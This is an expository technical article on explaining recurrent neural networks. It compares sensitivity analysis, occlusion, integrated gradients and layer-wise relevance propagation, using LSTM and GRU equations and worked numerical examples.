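# Relevance propagation and sensitivity analysis as explanation methods for recurrent neural networks

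## What a recurrent network computes and what a heatmap explains

A recurrent neural network (RNN) processes a sequence one element at a time and keeps a running summary of the elements so far. The sequence may be the words of a sentence or a day of sensor readings. At the end, the network outputs one number, such as a forecast, or several, such as a score for each of five categories. It can have millions of weights, and inspecting them reveals little about why it classified one film review as hostile and another as friendly. Explanation methods take one input at a time and give each of its elements a score. Software usually displays these scores as a heatmap, in which colour shows how high or low each element scored.

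Most work on recurrent networks computes these scores by sensitivity analysis or relevance propagation. Sensitivity analysis scores an input by how much the output changes when the input changes. Relevance propagation, best known as layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), divides the output among the inputs by a backward pass through the network. Researchers developed both methods for feed-forward networks, where signals pass once through a stack of layers. To apply them to a recurrent network, researchers must also account for its memory and, in the most common designs, the multiplications that control that memory.

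### The hidden state and the unrolled network

The running summary is a vector of numbers, the hidden state. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, write its update in a general form:

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $h_{t-1}$ is the hidden state after the previous step, and $F$ is a nonlinear function. In the simplest networks $F$ is a weighted sum followed by a squashing function:

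$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

The matrices $W$ and $U$ and the bias vector $b$ hold the learned weights, and tanh maps every component into the range from −1 to 1. The network uses the same weights for every word, so it can handle sentences of any length. After three words the network holds only $h_3$, so the first word can affect the output only through its effect on $h_1$, which feeds into $h_2$ and then $h_3$.

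Unrolling a recurrent network means making a copy of it for every time step and connecting each copy to the next, which produces an ordinary feed-forward graph. A sequence of $T$ steps becomes a network $T$ layers deep, with the same weights in each layer and a new input entering at each. *Fundamentals of Recurrent Neural Network (RNN) and Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) Network* (2018) points out that the recurrent and unrolled networks behave identically for a finite number of steps. LRP needs a graph without loops, so it works on recurrent networks only when they are unrolled.

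### Backpropagation through time

Training adjusts a network's weights using the gradient of an error, which backpropagation computes layer by layer, starting from the output. Backpropagation through time applies the same procedure to the unrolled graph and adds the contributions from all time steps, because every step uses the same weights. Several researchers derived it independently, and Paul Werbos popularised it in 1990, according to *Reservoir Computing* (2025).

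The trouble lies in the length of the chain. By the chain rule, the effect of the state at step $k$ on the state at a later step $t$ is a product with one factor per step:

$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_k} = \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} \cdot \frac{\partial h_{t-1}}{\partial h_{t-2}} \cdots \frac{\partial h_{k+1}}{\partial h_k}$$

Each factor is a Jacobian, a matrix of the partial derivatives of one state with respect to the state before it. In a network with a single hidden unit and no squashing function, the product over 50 steps is about 0.005 if the recurrent weight is 0.9 and about 117 if it is 1.1. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, extended this to full networks. Let $\gamma$ be the steepest slope of the squashing function, which is 1 for tanh and 1/4 for the logistic sigmoid. If the norm of the recurrent matrix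 (the most it can stretch any vector) is below $1/\gamma$, gradients vanish, meaning that the long-range terms shrink exponentially with the number of steps between $k$ and $t$. If the norm is above $1/\gamma$, gradients can explode but do not always do so.

Exploding gradients have a simple remedy. Pascanu and colleagues proposed scaling the gradient down whenever its norm exceeds a threshold. Vanishing gradients are harder to fix, and they matter beyond training. If the product of the derivatives between successive states is close to zero in a trained network, a small change to an early state barely changes the later state. The derivative of the output with respect to an early input contains the same kind of product, so vanishing gradients also affect any explanation method that relies on derivatives.

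### LSTM and GRU

The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, attacks the vanishing gradient by adding a second vector, the cell state, that the network updates by addition. Most LSTMs follow the equations below, which Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, set out in slightly different notation:

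$$z_t = \tanh(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z) \quad \text{(cell input)}$$

$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i) \quad \text{(input gate)}$$

$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f) \quad \text{(forget gate)}$$

$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o) \quad \text{(output gate)}$$

$$c_t = i_t \odot z_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1} \quad \text{(cell state)}$$

$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t) \quad \text{(cell output, or hidden state)}$$

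The logistic sigmoid $\sigma$ maps its argument to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors component by component. The cell input is new content that the network might store. The input gate controls how much of it enters the cell, the forget gate controls how much of the old cell state remains, and the output gate controls how much of the cell state passes to the rest of the network. For example, if one component of the old cell state is 2, the forget gate is 1, the cell input is 0.5 and the input gate is 0.9, the new cell state is 2 + 0.45 = 2.45. With the output gate at 0.2, the hidden state is only about 0.2, so the cell can hold a large value for many steps while passing on little of it.

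Each of the three products in these equations multiplies a signal by a gate, a factor between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the signal passes. The additive update helps training because the derivative along the direct path from $c_{t-1}$ to $c_t$ is just the forget gate. Where that gate stays at or near 1, an error signal travels back through many steps almost unscaled. In a simple RNN, by contrast, the most recent inputs get most of the credit.

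The gated recurrent unit (GRU), which Cho and colleagues introduced in 2014, has no separate cell state and only two gates, a reset gate $r_t = \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1})$ and an update gate $u_t = \sigma(W_u x_t + U_u h_{t-1})$. It blends the old hidden state with a candidate $\tilde h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U(r_t \odot h_{t-1}))$ in proportions that add up to one:

$$h_t = u_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1-u_t) \odot \tilde h_t$$

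### Recurrent networks in 2025 and 2026

LSTMs and their relatives led language processing until the Transformer, an architecture whose attention layers compare each element of a sequence directly with the others, displaced them. Recurrence has since come back, mostly in a different form. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) gives the general equations of the state-space model, the design behind the Mamba family:

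$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t^\top h_t$$

The old state enters linearly, with no tanh around it. In Mamba, however, the factors $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ depend on the input, so a signal is still multiplied by something gate-like.

Large language models now commonly mix such layers with attention. *M²RNN* (2026) describes one attention layer for every seven recurrent layers as common practice in production models. In the Qwen3.5 family, three Gated DeltaNet layers, which are recurrent, precede each full attention layer. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) examined twelve public hybrids from Qwen3.5 and three other families, with between 1.2 and 397 billion parameters. Recurrent layers are attractive because their state has a fixed size, while attention needs a cache that grows with the text. This advantage depends on long inputs. The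 *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model for short completions inside a code editor, found every hybrid tested slower than pure attention on short texts.

Networks closer to the classical LSTM are still used in time-series forecasting. TiRex, a forecasting model with 35 million parameters, uses an extended LSTM that replaces the sigmoid with an exponential function (*Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*, 2026). Its successor, *TiRex-2* (2026), stacks twelve blocks from the same family. Most experiments on explaining LSTMs date from 2017 to 2020. Their results apply most directly to models of this kind, and applying them to the hybrids requires more caution.

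### From the last hidden state to a score for each word

An explanation needs a definite quantity to explain. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) uses a typical network, which sorts sentences from film reviews into five classes from very negative to very positive. The network has two LSTMs, one of which processes the words in reverse order. A final linear layer takes the last hidden states of both and computes one number per class. The number $f_c(x)$ for class $c$ is the prediction score (this $f$ does not refer to the forget gate $f_t$).

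Classifiers usually convert these scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials. LRP normally explains the scores themselves. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*, a 2019 study of how people walk, removes the softmax before the backward pass. Explaining the probability instead would mix evidence for one class with evidence against its rivals, since the probability of "very positive" can rise merely because the score for "positive" fell.

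The user has to choose the target class, which is the class whose score the method explains. For example, the true class of the review sentence "it never fails to engage us" is very positive, but the network misclassified it. A heatmap for the predicted class helps show what led the network to its mistake, while a heatmap for the true class helps show which words counted for and against the right answer. Arras and colleagues used the true class for all their heatmaps. Since a word can support one class and oppose another, a heatmap is very hard to interpret unless it names its target class.

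The inputs need some care as well. A network cannot multiply a word by a weight, so each word enters as an embedding, a learned vector that tends to be similar for words with similar uses. In the film-review network it has 60 components. An explanation method gives each component its own score, but no person can read meaning into component 37. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, accordingly define an explanation as a collection of features from a domain that people can interpret, and they count words as such a domain but not embeddings. The usual solution is to add up the scores of all components $d$ of the word at position $t$:

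$$R_t = \sum_d R_{t,d}$$

The same summation combines the scores of a pixel's three colour channels, or of several sensors at one time step. Signed scores can cancel when summed, so a word whose components score +3 and −3 gets a total of zero, the same as a word the network ignored. Squared scores cannot cancel, but they do not show whether the word counted for or against the class.

### What would change the output, and what makes it up

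Someone looking at a heatmap may want to know which inputs would change the output if they were different, or which inputs contributed to the present output. These questions can have different answers. Suppose a model reads two sensor values and computes the score $5x_1 + x_2$, and the readings are $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 3$. The score is 3. Raising the first reading by one unit would add 5 to the score, while raising the second by one unit would add only 1, so the output is five times as sensitive to the first sensor. But the entire score came from the second sensor, because the first reading was 0.

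Montavon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network that detects cars. Sensitivity analysis answers "what makes this image more/less a car?", while relevance propagation answers "what makes this image a car?" Which question matters depends on the user. An engineer worried that a small measurement error could change a forecast needs to know how the output responds to small changes in the input, while an auditor who suspects that a network bases its diagnoses on the wrong part of the record needs to know how much each part contributed to the score.

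Both questions are harder to answer for a real network than for the weighted sum. How far the output moves depends on the size of the change, since a nonlinear function can be flat near the present input and steep further away. Dividing the score between the inputs is harder still. If the score is a product, $x_1 x_2$, and the readings are 2 and 3, the score is 6, but it would be 0 if either reading were 0, and arithmetic alone provides no way to split the 6 between them. Every gate in an LSTM poses this problem because it multiplies one signal by another.

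### How the methods developed

Attempts to score the inputs of neural networks go back at least to the 1990s. Mørch, Kjems and colleagues (1995), in *Visualization of neural networks using saliency maps*, trained a network to estimate from brain scans how often people moved their eyes. They defined the saliency of each point in the scan as the change in the network's training error when that point was removed, and the largest cluster of salient points lay in the visual cortex. Also in 1995, Dimopoulos, Bourret and Lek, in *Use of some sensitivity criteria for choosing networks with good generalization ability*, summed the squared gradients of the output over the training data to choose, among networks that had all learned the data well enough, the one likely to do best on new data. The sum was an unreliable guide, with a correlation with the error on new data that ranged from 0.09 to 0.87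 across four small experiments. Both measures describe a network over a whole data set. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, addressed single predictions by using the gradient of a class score to draw a saliency map for one image and one class.

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, July 2015) introduced LRP as a way to break an image classifier's output into contributions from single pixels. The paper defined LRP by a set of constraints, chiefly that total relevance must stay the same from layer to layer. Many rules satisfy these constraints, and the choice among them was largely heuristic. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, December 2015; journal version 2017) offered a principled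 basis for that choice by approximating the function at each neuron separately with a first-order Taylor expansion. The resulting rules were similar to the existing ones.

None of this covered a neuron that multiplies the outputs of two others. In 2017, Arras and colleagues proposed a rule for that case, which extended LRP to the LSTM. Other groups proposed their own rules for products in work on machine translation and reinforcement learning. In 2019, Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues justified the 2017 rule using deep Taylor decomposition.

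## Sensitivity, or how far the output moves when an input changes

Sensitivity analysis scores each input by a partial derivative, the rate at which the prediction score changes when that input changes by a tiny amount and all the others stay as they are. The usual definition squares the derivative:

$$R_i = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)\right)^2$$

Backpropagation computes the derivatives for all inputs at once. It works as in training, except that it starts from the prediction score instead of the error and continues past the weights to the inputs. A heatmap therefore requires one forward pass and one backward pass.

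The scores add up to the squared length of the gradient, which is the vector of all the partial derivatives:

$$\sum_i R_i = \lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert_2^2$$

This total measures how steep the function is at the present input, and steepness has no fixed relation to the size of the prediction score. With readings of 0 and 3, the two-sensor model $5x_1 + x_2$ has a prediction score of 3, but its sensitivity scores are 25 and 1, totaling 26. If the second reading were 300, the prediction score would be 300 and the sensitivity scores would not change. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, likewise noted that the total for a classifier of newsgroup posts is not directly related to the amount of evidence for the target class.

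Squaring removes the derivative's sign, so a word with a derivative of −3 gets the same sensitivity score as a word with a derivative of +3. In the 2017 film-review study, Arras and colleagues ranked every word in 2,210 test sentences by its sensitivity score for the class "very positive". The top ten included "broken-down", "lackadaisical" and "mournfully". Keeping the sign would not fully solve this. With a derivative of +3, the class score rises when the input rises, but if the input's value is −2, its contribution in a linear model is −6.

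Some researchers use the absolute value of the derivative instead of its square. Both rank single inputs the same way, but they can rank words differently because a word's score is a sum over many components. Suppose one word has the derivatives 3 and 0 and another has 2 and 2. Adding squares ranks the first word higher, 9 to 8, while adding absolute values ranks the second higher, 4 to 3.

The size of a derivative also depends on the input's units. A derivative with respect to wind speed in kilometres per hour is 3.6 times smaller than one in metres per second, and its square is about 13 times smaller. Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2022) therefore advise users of *NeuralSens*, a software package for sensitivity analysis, to normalise the inputs first.

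### From choosing networks to explaining sentences

In 1995, Dimopoulos and colleagues chose among networks by their summed squared gradients because a network that has fitted the noise in its training data tends to react strongly to small changes in its input. They also noted that the first derivative describes the function at only one point and can be quite different a short distance away. An index that combined first and second derivatives did better in the same four small experiments, where they found correlations of 0.66 to 0.96 with the error on new data.

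Ecologists then turned the derivatives into a measure of how much each variable matters. In 2003 Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek, in *Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables*, compared seven methods on a network that predicted the density of trout nests from features of the habitat. They judged partial derivatives the most useful because these gave the most complete results. That is a judgement of convenience more than of correctness, since nobody knew the true contribution of each feature. To describe a whole data set, Pizarroso and colleagues square the derivative for each of the $N$ samples, take the mean and then the square root:

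$$S_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x^{(n)})\right)^2}$$

In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) applied the method to recurrent networks and single sentences. They trained a simple recurrent network, an LSTM and a bidirectional LSTM to classify the sentiment of film reviews, then plotted the absolute derivative for every component of every word vector. For "I hate the movie", all three networks were most sensitive to "hate". The LSTM's map focused more sharply on that word than the simple network's, and the bidirectional LSTM's map was sharper still.

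They also examined a network that reads a sentence and then writes it back out word by word. When it was about to write "hate", its output was most sensitive to the part of the input around "hate". The input's influence faded later in the sentence. Before writing "boring", the network was more sensitive to "plot" and "is", which it had just written, than to "boring" in the original sentence. These observations come from a few heatmaps, so they illustrate the method but don't test it.

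### Why early inputs tend to score low

For an input at step $t$ of a sequence with $T$ steps, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_T}\cdot\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_{T-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial h_{t+1}}{\partial h_t}\cdot\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}$$

All the factors except the first and the last are the step-to-step Jacobians behind vanishing gradients, and an earlier input has more of them.

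A memory that holds a single number makes this concrete. At each step it keeps half of its old content and adds the new input:

$$c_t = 0.5\,c_{t-1} + x_t$$

A recurrent cell that halves its content and adds the new input at each step starts at 0 and receives the inputs 4, 0 and 1. Its content is 4 after the first step, 2 after the second and 0.5 · 2 + 1 = 2 after the third, which is the output. Each step-to-step Jacobian is 0.5, so the gradient of the output is 1 for the last input, 0.5 for the second and 0.25 for the first.

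| Step | Input | Gradient | Squared gradient | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | | | 1.3125 | 2 |

The last input has the largest squared gradient, so the output reacts most strongly to small changes in it. This would help someone decide which input to measure most carefully. But the second input's squared gradient is four times as large as the first's, even though the second input was 0 and added nothing to the output. Because this memory is linear, the squared gradients would be the same for any three inputs.

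The last column multiplies each gradient by the value of its input:

$$R_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)\cdot x_i$$

These scores do show what made up the output. The first input, 4, had shrunk to 1 by the end, the 0 contributed nothing, and the last input contributed 1. The scores add up to the output of 2 because the output is a weighted sum of the inputs with no constant term. In a nonlinear network, gradient × input is only a first-order approximation, and the scores can add up to a total far from the prediction score. For the product $x_1x_2$ with inputs 2 and 3, each input gets a score of 6, so the scores total 12 although the output is 6.

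Converting wind speed from kilometres per hour to metres per second leaves gradient × input unchanged, because the changes in the derivative and the value cancel. Moving the zero point of the scale does change the result. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* that zero represents the average value after the usual normalisation, so an input close to its average scores close to zero.

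Squaring the gradient makes the scores of early inputs fade twice as fast on a logarithmic scale. If an LSTM's forget gate stays at 0.9 for 20 steps, the gradient along the direct path between the cell states shrinks by a factor of about 0.12, or about 0.015 after squaring. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) argued in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* that the forget gate therefore controls how much of an early input's score survives.

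One test used sequences of 100 steps of random noise, with a block of signal at a known place. When the block lay between steps 30 and 70, the LSTM classified 98.6% of the sequences correctly, so it must have used the block. Yet the overlap between the gradient heatmap and the signal was 0.000, where 1 would be a perfect match. The measure was harsh, since even a block at the end of the sequence reached only 0.019. When the block came in the first 30 steps, the LSTM was right 53.4% of the time, little better than guessing. Low scores on signals that a network never learned to use don't show a fault in the explanation method.

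### Replacing an input with zero

A derivative describes the effect of vanishingly small changes, but many practical questions concern large ones, and the derivative can mislead even for modest changes. Gholizadeh and Zhou (2021) warn in *Model Explainability in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing* that a derivative estimated by nudging the input can vary considerably with the size of the nudge. Backpropagation computes the exact derivative without requiring a nudge size, but that derivative may still poorly predict the effect of a realistic change.

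Occlusion makes one large change. It replaces an input with zero, runs the network again and records how far the prediction score fell:

$$R_i = f(x) - f(x_{|x_i=0})$$

Occluding a word means setting its whole embedding to zero. A positive score means that the prediction score was higher with the input than without it, and a negative score means that it was lower. For the three-step memory, occlusion gives 1, 0 and 1, the same as gradient × input, because the memory is linear and the two methods always agree on linear functions. For a nonlinear function they usually differ, and the occlusion scores need not add up to the output.

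Word omission deletes the word instead of blanking it. This also shortens the sequence, which can matter a great deal in a recurrent network. Without its first input, the memory receives 0 and 1 and outputs 1 instead of 2, so the first input scores 1. Without the second, it receives 4 and 1 and outputs 3, so the second input scores −1. Without the third, it receives 4 and 0 and outputs 2, so the third input scores 0. The second input gets a negative score, even though it is 0, because removing it moves the 4 one step closer to the end, so less of the 4 decays. Omission therefore mixes the effect of an input's content with the effect of the time it takes up. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) used only occlusion in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* because omission had performed worse in an earlier experiment on grammatical agreement.

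They computed occlusion in two ways, from differences between prediction scores and from differences between probabilities. Suppose a classifier has two classes, the rival class has a score of 0, and removing a word lowers the target score by 2. If the target score falls from 1 to −1, the probability drops from 73% to 27%. If it falls from 6 to 4, the probability drops only from 99.8% to 98.2%. The score difference is the same in both cases, but the probability difference is about 30 times smaller in the second. Removing a word can also greatly lower the target probability without changing the target score, by raising the rival class's score. Probability differences are therefore useful for explaining the final decision, while score differences are useful for examining the evidence for one class.

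Occlusion takes a lot of computation for long inputs. It needs a separate forward pass over the whole sequence for every word, so the work grows with the square of the length. For a record of 1,000 time steps, the gradient takes roughly 2,000 step computations and occlusion takes about a million.

### Saturation

A function saturates when it becomes flat, so that further changes to the input hardly affect the output. The squashing functions in a recurrent network saturate at both ends. An input that decides the outcome by pushing a unit into a flat region can therefore have a gradient close to zero.

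This can also happen through time. Consider a network with one hidden unit and the update $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + x_t)$, which starts at 0. If the first input is 1 and the next ten are 0, the state climbs to about 0.957 and stays there. If the first input is −1 instead, the state settles at about −0.957. The network has stored one bit of information, and the first input alone determined it. Yet the derivative of the final state with respect to that input is about 0.00000002, and changing the input from 1 to 1.1 makes no noticeable difference to the final state. Occlusion, by contrast, gives the first input a score of 0.957, because the state would have remained at 0 if that input had been 0.

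According to Pascanu and colleagues, when gradients vanish because the product of Jacobians goes to zero, the network is close to settling into a stable state that it would have reached from anywhere nearby. A tiny gradient therefore shows that small changes to the early input would not matter, but a large change could still move the network into a different stable state.

Li and colleagues found a similar problem in a real classifier. For "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the gradients of their simple recurrent network were high only for the second clause. But the network correctly classified the sentence as very negative, and it classified "though the plot is interesting" alone as positive with high confidence. It must therefore have relied on the first clause, even though the gradients there were low. Li and colleagues suggested that first derivatives may approximate the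 contributions of words too roughly when the function is highly nonlinear.

Occlusion can handle saturation caused by one input but can fail when either of two inputs is enough to saturate the output. Take $\tanh(x_1 + x_2)$ with both inputs equal to 4. The output is almost exactly 1. Setting either input to zero leaves $\tanh(4)$, which is 0.9993, so each gets a score of about 0.0007. Someone who saw only these scores would conclude that neither input mattered, although setting both to zero would lower the output to 0. A review that calls a film "dreadful" and "awful" can produce the same pattern.

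### Inputs unlike any in the training data

Changing an input can produce one that the network was never trained to handle, so its output may be unreliable. No word has an embedding of all zeros, and a sentence with a missing word is often ungrammatical. A weather record with zero pressure at one station and normal pressure all around it is physically impossible. If the prediction score falls sharply after an occlusion, the occluded input may have been important, or the drop may only reflect how unusual the altered input is.

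The same problem affects other methods that vary one input and hold the rest fixed. Pizarroso and colleagues note it in an older technique that traces the output over an input's whole range. As one remedy, Higgs and colleagues suggest changing physically coherent groups of inputs at once, such as neighbouring regions or variables that move together, so that the altered state could occur in nature.

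Derivatives describe the network at the actual input, so they largely avoid strange inputs. But a small step in the embedding of "hate" still leads to a vector that belongs to no word, and the training data do little to determine how the network responds to it.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in 2017, deal with saturation by breaking one large change into many small ones. The user chooses a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of information, often all zeros. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, computes the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average gradient for each input by the distance that input has moved:

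$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. By the chain rule, the change in the output over each small step is the sum, over all inputs, of the gradient multiplied by the distance moved. Adding up the steps gives the whole change, so the scores satisfy

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

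For $\tanh(x_1 + x_2)$ with both inputs at 4, integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives each input a score of 0.5. The gradient is tiny at the end of the path but large near the beginning, where nearly all of the output's increase occurs. For the product of 2 and 3, each input gets 3, half of the output. For the linear memory, the scores are again 1, 0 and 1.

A computer approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of points, each of which needs a forward and a backward pass. The approximation can be badly wrong for a recurrent network. In the one-bit memory above, the final state jumps from 0 to nearly its full value within the first 1% of the path. A sum over the midpoints of 50 equal steps misses the jump and gives the first input a score below 0.01 instead of 0.957. Comparing the sum of the scores with $f(x) - f(x')$ reveals the error and is worth doing routinely.

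The choice of baseline also changes the scores. Higgs and colleagues describe work by Mamalakis and colleagues (2023) on a network that estimated the average global temperature from a map. With a baseline of zero, the scores explained why the estimate was 15.4 °C and not 0 °C, and highlighted the tropics and subtropics. With the average for 1850–1880 as the baseline, they explained why 2022 was warmer than that period, and highlighted land and mid-latitude oceans. Both sets of scores are legitimate, but readers need to know the baseline to interpret them.

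Time series raise a further difficulty. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) observe in *TIMING* that a straight path from zero shrinks every value in the series by the same factor. The path therefore shows how the network reacts to fainter copies of the whole pattern, but not how it reacts when part of the pattern is missing. Many of these copies also look unlike anything in the training data. *Time Interpret* (2023) describes an earlier variant, temporal integrated gradients, which cuts the series off at a given time and interpolates only the last data point, keeping the past fixed.

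Jang and colleagues instead hold random stretches of the series at their true values and shrink the rest. Let $M$ be a mask that is 1 for the values to be shrunk and 0 for the values to be held. The points on the path are then

$$\alpha\,(M \odot x) + (1 - M)\odot x$$

A value's score is averaged over the random masks that shrink it. The masks cover stretches of the series instead of scattered single points, which preserves some of its short patterns. To save time, the method draws a new mask at each point on a single path instead of following a complete path for every mask. The scores no longer add up to a known quantity, because each mask has its own starting point and would give a different total.

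The gain was modest on Jang and colleagues' main test, in which a one-layer GRU predicted deaths in hospital from patient records. They removed values one at a time, starting with the highest scores, and added up the resulting changes in the predicted probabilities. After 50 removals the total was 0.366 for the new method and 0.342 for ordinary integrated gradients, each with a standard error of 0.021. On data from industrial boilers the new method did about twice as well. They devised this measure, and it too replaces values with zeros or averages, so it partly depends on how the network treats unfamiliar inputs.

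### Where sensitivity is the right measure

The sum of squared gradients makes a poor account of a prediction, but it has an exact use when the inputs contain errors. If the errors are small, independent and equally large, with variance $\sigma^2$, the variance they cause in the output is approximately

$$\sigma^2 \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

The squared gradient norm is therefore the factor by which the network amplifies noise, and each sensitivity score is one input's share of that factor. In the three-step memory, the last input accounts for 76% of the noise in the output and the first for 5%, although each contributed half of the output. If only one sensor reading could be made more accurate, improving the last would reduce the output noise most.

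Weather forecasters relied on sensitivities long before they used neural networks. Their adjoint models compute how a forecast quantity, such as the wind energy in a storm, would respond to small changes in the initial state of the atmosphere. Higgs and colleagues explain that the gradient of a neural forecasting model is the same mathematical quantity. Forecasters use this quantity to find where a small error would grow and where an extra observation would help most.

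Higgs and colleagues showed the difference between sensitivity and contribution on the Lorenz-63 system, three equations whose solutions circle one of two lobes and switch between them unpredictably. They trained a feed-forward network to predict the state a short time ahead. The gradients were largest in the region between the lobes, where a tiny change can send the system to either side. Gradient × input gave two of the three variables almost no score there because their values were close to zero, so it would have hidden the instability that a forecaster most needs to see. Across the system, the signed scores from sensitivity and contribution methods were almost uncorrelated.

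Questions about intervention also require sensitivity, but the derivative must keep its sign, because someone who wants to raise the output needs to know which way to move the input. Higgs and colleagues report that Vonich and Hakim (2026) used gradients through GraphCast, a neural weather model, to find corrections to the initial conditions that cut the error of ten-day forecasts by 86%. For a large intervention, the derivative is only a starting point, and it is safer to run the network on the altered input.

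A network's sensitivity can still differ from that of the system it models. In the Lorenz experiment, the network's gradients agreed least with the true equations inside the lobes, where its forecasts were best. Errors grow slowly there, so a network can predict well without having learned how the system responds to change. Higgs and colleagues also describe a 2026 comparison by Tian and colleagues in which GraphCast's sensitivity to moisture was about ten times that of a conventional weather model. The gradients were numerically exact, so the error was in how the network responded to moisture.

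## Relevance, or how the output is divided among the inputs

Relevance propagation divides the prediction score among the inputs. If a network gives a film review a score of 5 for "very positive", LRP distributes 5 units of relevance among the words. Squared gradients, by contrast, add up to a total that has no fixed relation to the score. Bach and colleagues interpret positive relevance as evidence for the class and negative relevance as evidence against it.

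### The backward pass

LRP starts with an ordinary forward pass and stores the value of every neuron. The backward pass then works as follows:

1. Give the output neuron of the target class a relevance equal to the prediction score, and give every other output neuron zero.
2. Divide the relevance of each neuron among the neurons that feed into it. The amount that flows down one connection, from neuron $j$ to the lower neuron $i$, is a message, $R_{i\leftarrow j}$.
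3. Add up the messages that arrive at each lower neuron. The sum is that neuron's relevance.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the next layer down, and stop at the inputs.

The messages have to satisfy two equations:

$$\sum_i R_{i\leftarrow j} = R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j}$$

Each neuron therefore passes on exactly as much relevance as it received. It follows that every layer has the same total, from the output down to the inputs:

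$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j = \sum_i R_i = \dots = \sum_{\text{inputs}} R$$

This property is called conservation. Montavon and colleagues compare it to an electrical circuit, where current divides at every junction but the amount flowing out equals the amount flowing in. They also point out that working through the network's graph lets a user trace just the relevance that passes through one chosen neuron, which sensitivity analysis does not allow.

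In an unrolled recurrent network, the inputs enter at different depths, so the backward pass reaches the last word first. By the time it arrives at the hidden state $h_t$, some relevance has already gone to later inputs. Conservation then takes the form

$$f(x) = \sum_k R_{h_t,k} + \sum_{s=t+1}^{T} R_{x_s}$$

where $k$ runs over the components of the hidden state. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) restores ordinary layers by copying the inputs. Each layer of the unrolled network then holds one hidden state together with all the inputs that the network has yet to read.

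### The epsilon-rule

Conservation fixes the total that a neuron passes on but not how it divides this total. The simplest choice is to divide in proportion to what each lower neuron contributed in the forward pass. Neuron $i$ has the activation $a_i$ and contributes $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ to neuron $j$, whose weighted sum is $z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j$ (this $z$ is not the cell input of an LSTM). The message is

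$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j$$

A neuron that computes $h = \max(0,\, 3a_1 - a_2)$, with $a_1 = 1$ and $a_2 = 2$, receives contributions of 3 and −2 and outputs 1. If this output is the prediction score, the neuron has a relevance of 1 and sends messages of 3 to $a_1$ and −2 to $a_2$. The negative score is appropriate because $a_2$ lowered the output. Both scores are larger in magnitude than the output because they partly cancel.

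The division causes trouble when contributions cancel almost completely. If $a_2$ is 2.99, the sum is only 0.01, and a neuron with a relevance of 1 would send messages of 300 and −299. The epsilon-rule prevents this with a stabiliser, a small positive constant $\varepsilon$ that pushes the denominator away from zero:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

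Here the sign counts as +1 when $z_j$ is zero. With a stabiliser of 0.5, the example neuron divides by 1.5 instead of 1 and sends messages of 2 and −1.33. These add up to 0.67, so the stabiliser has absorbed a third of the relevance.

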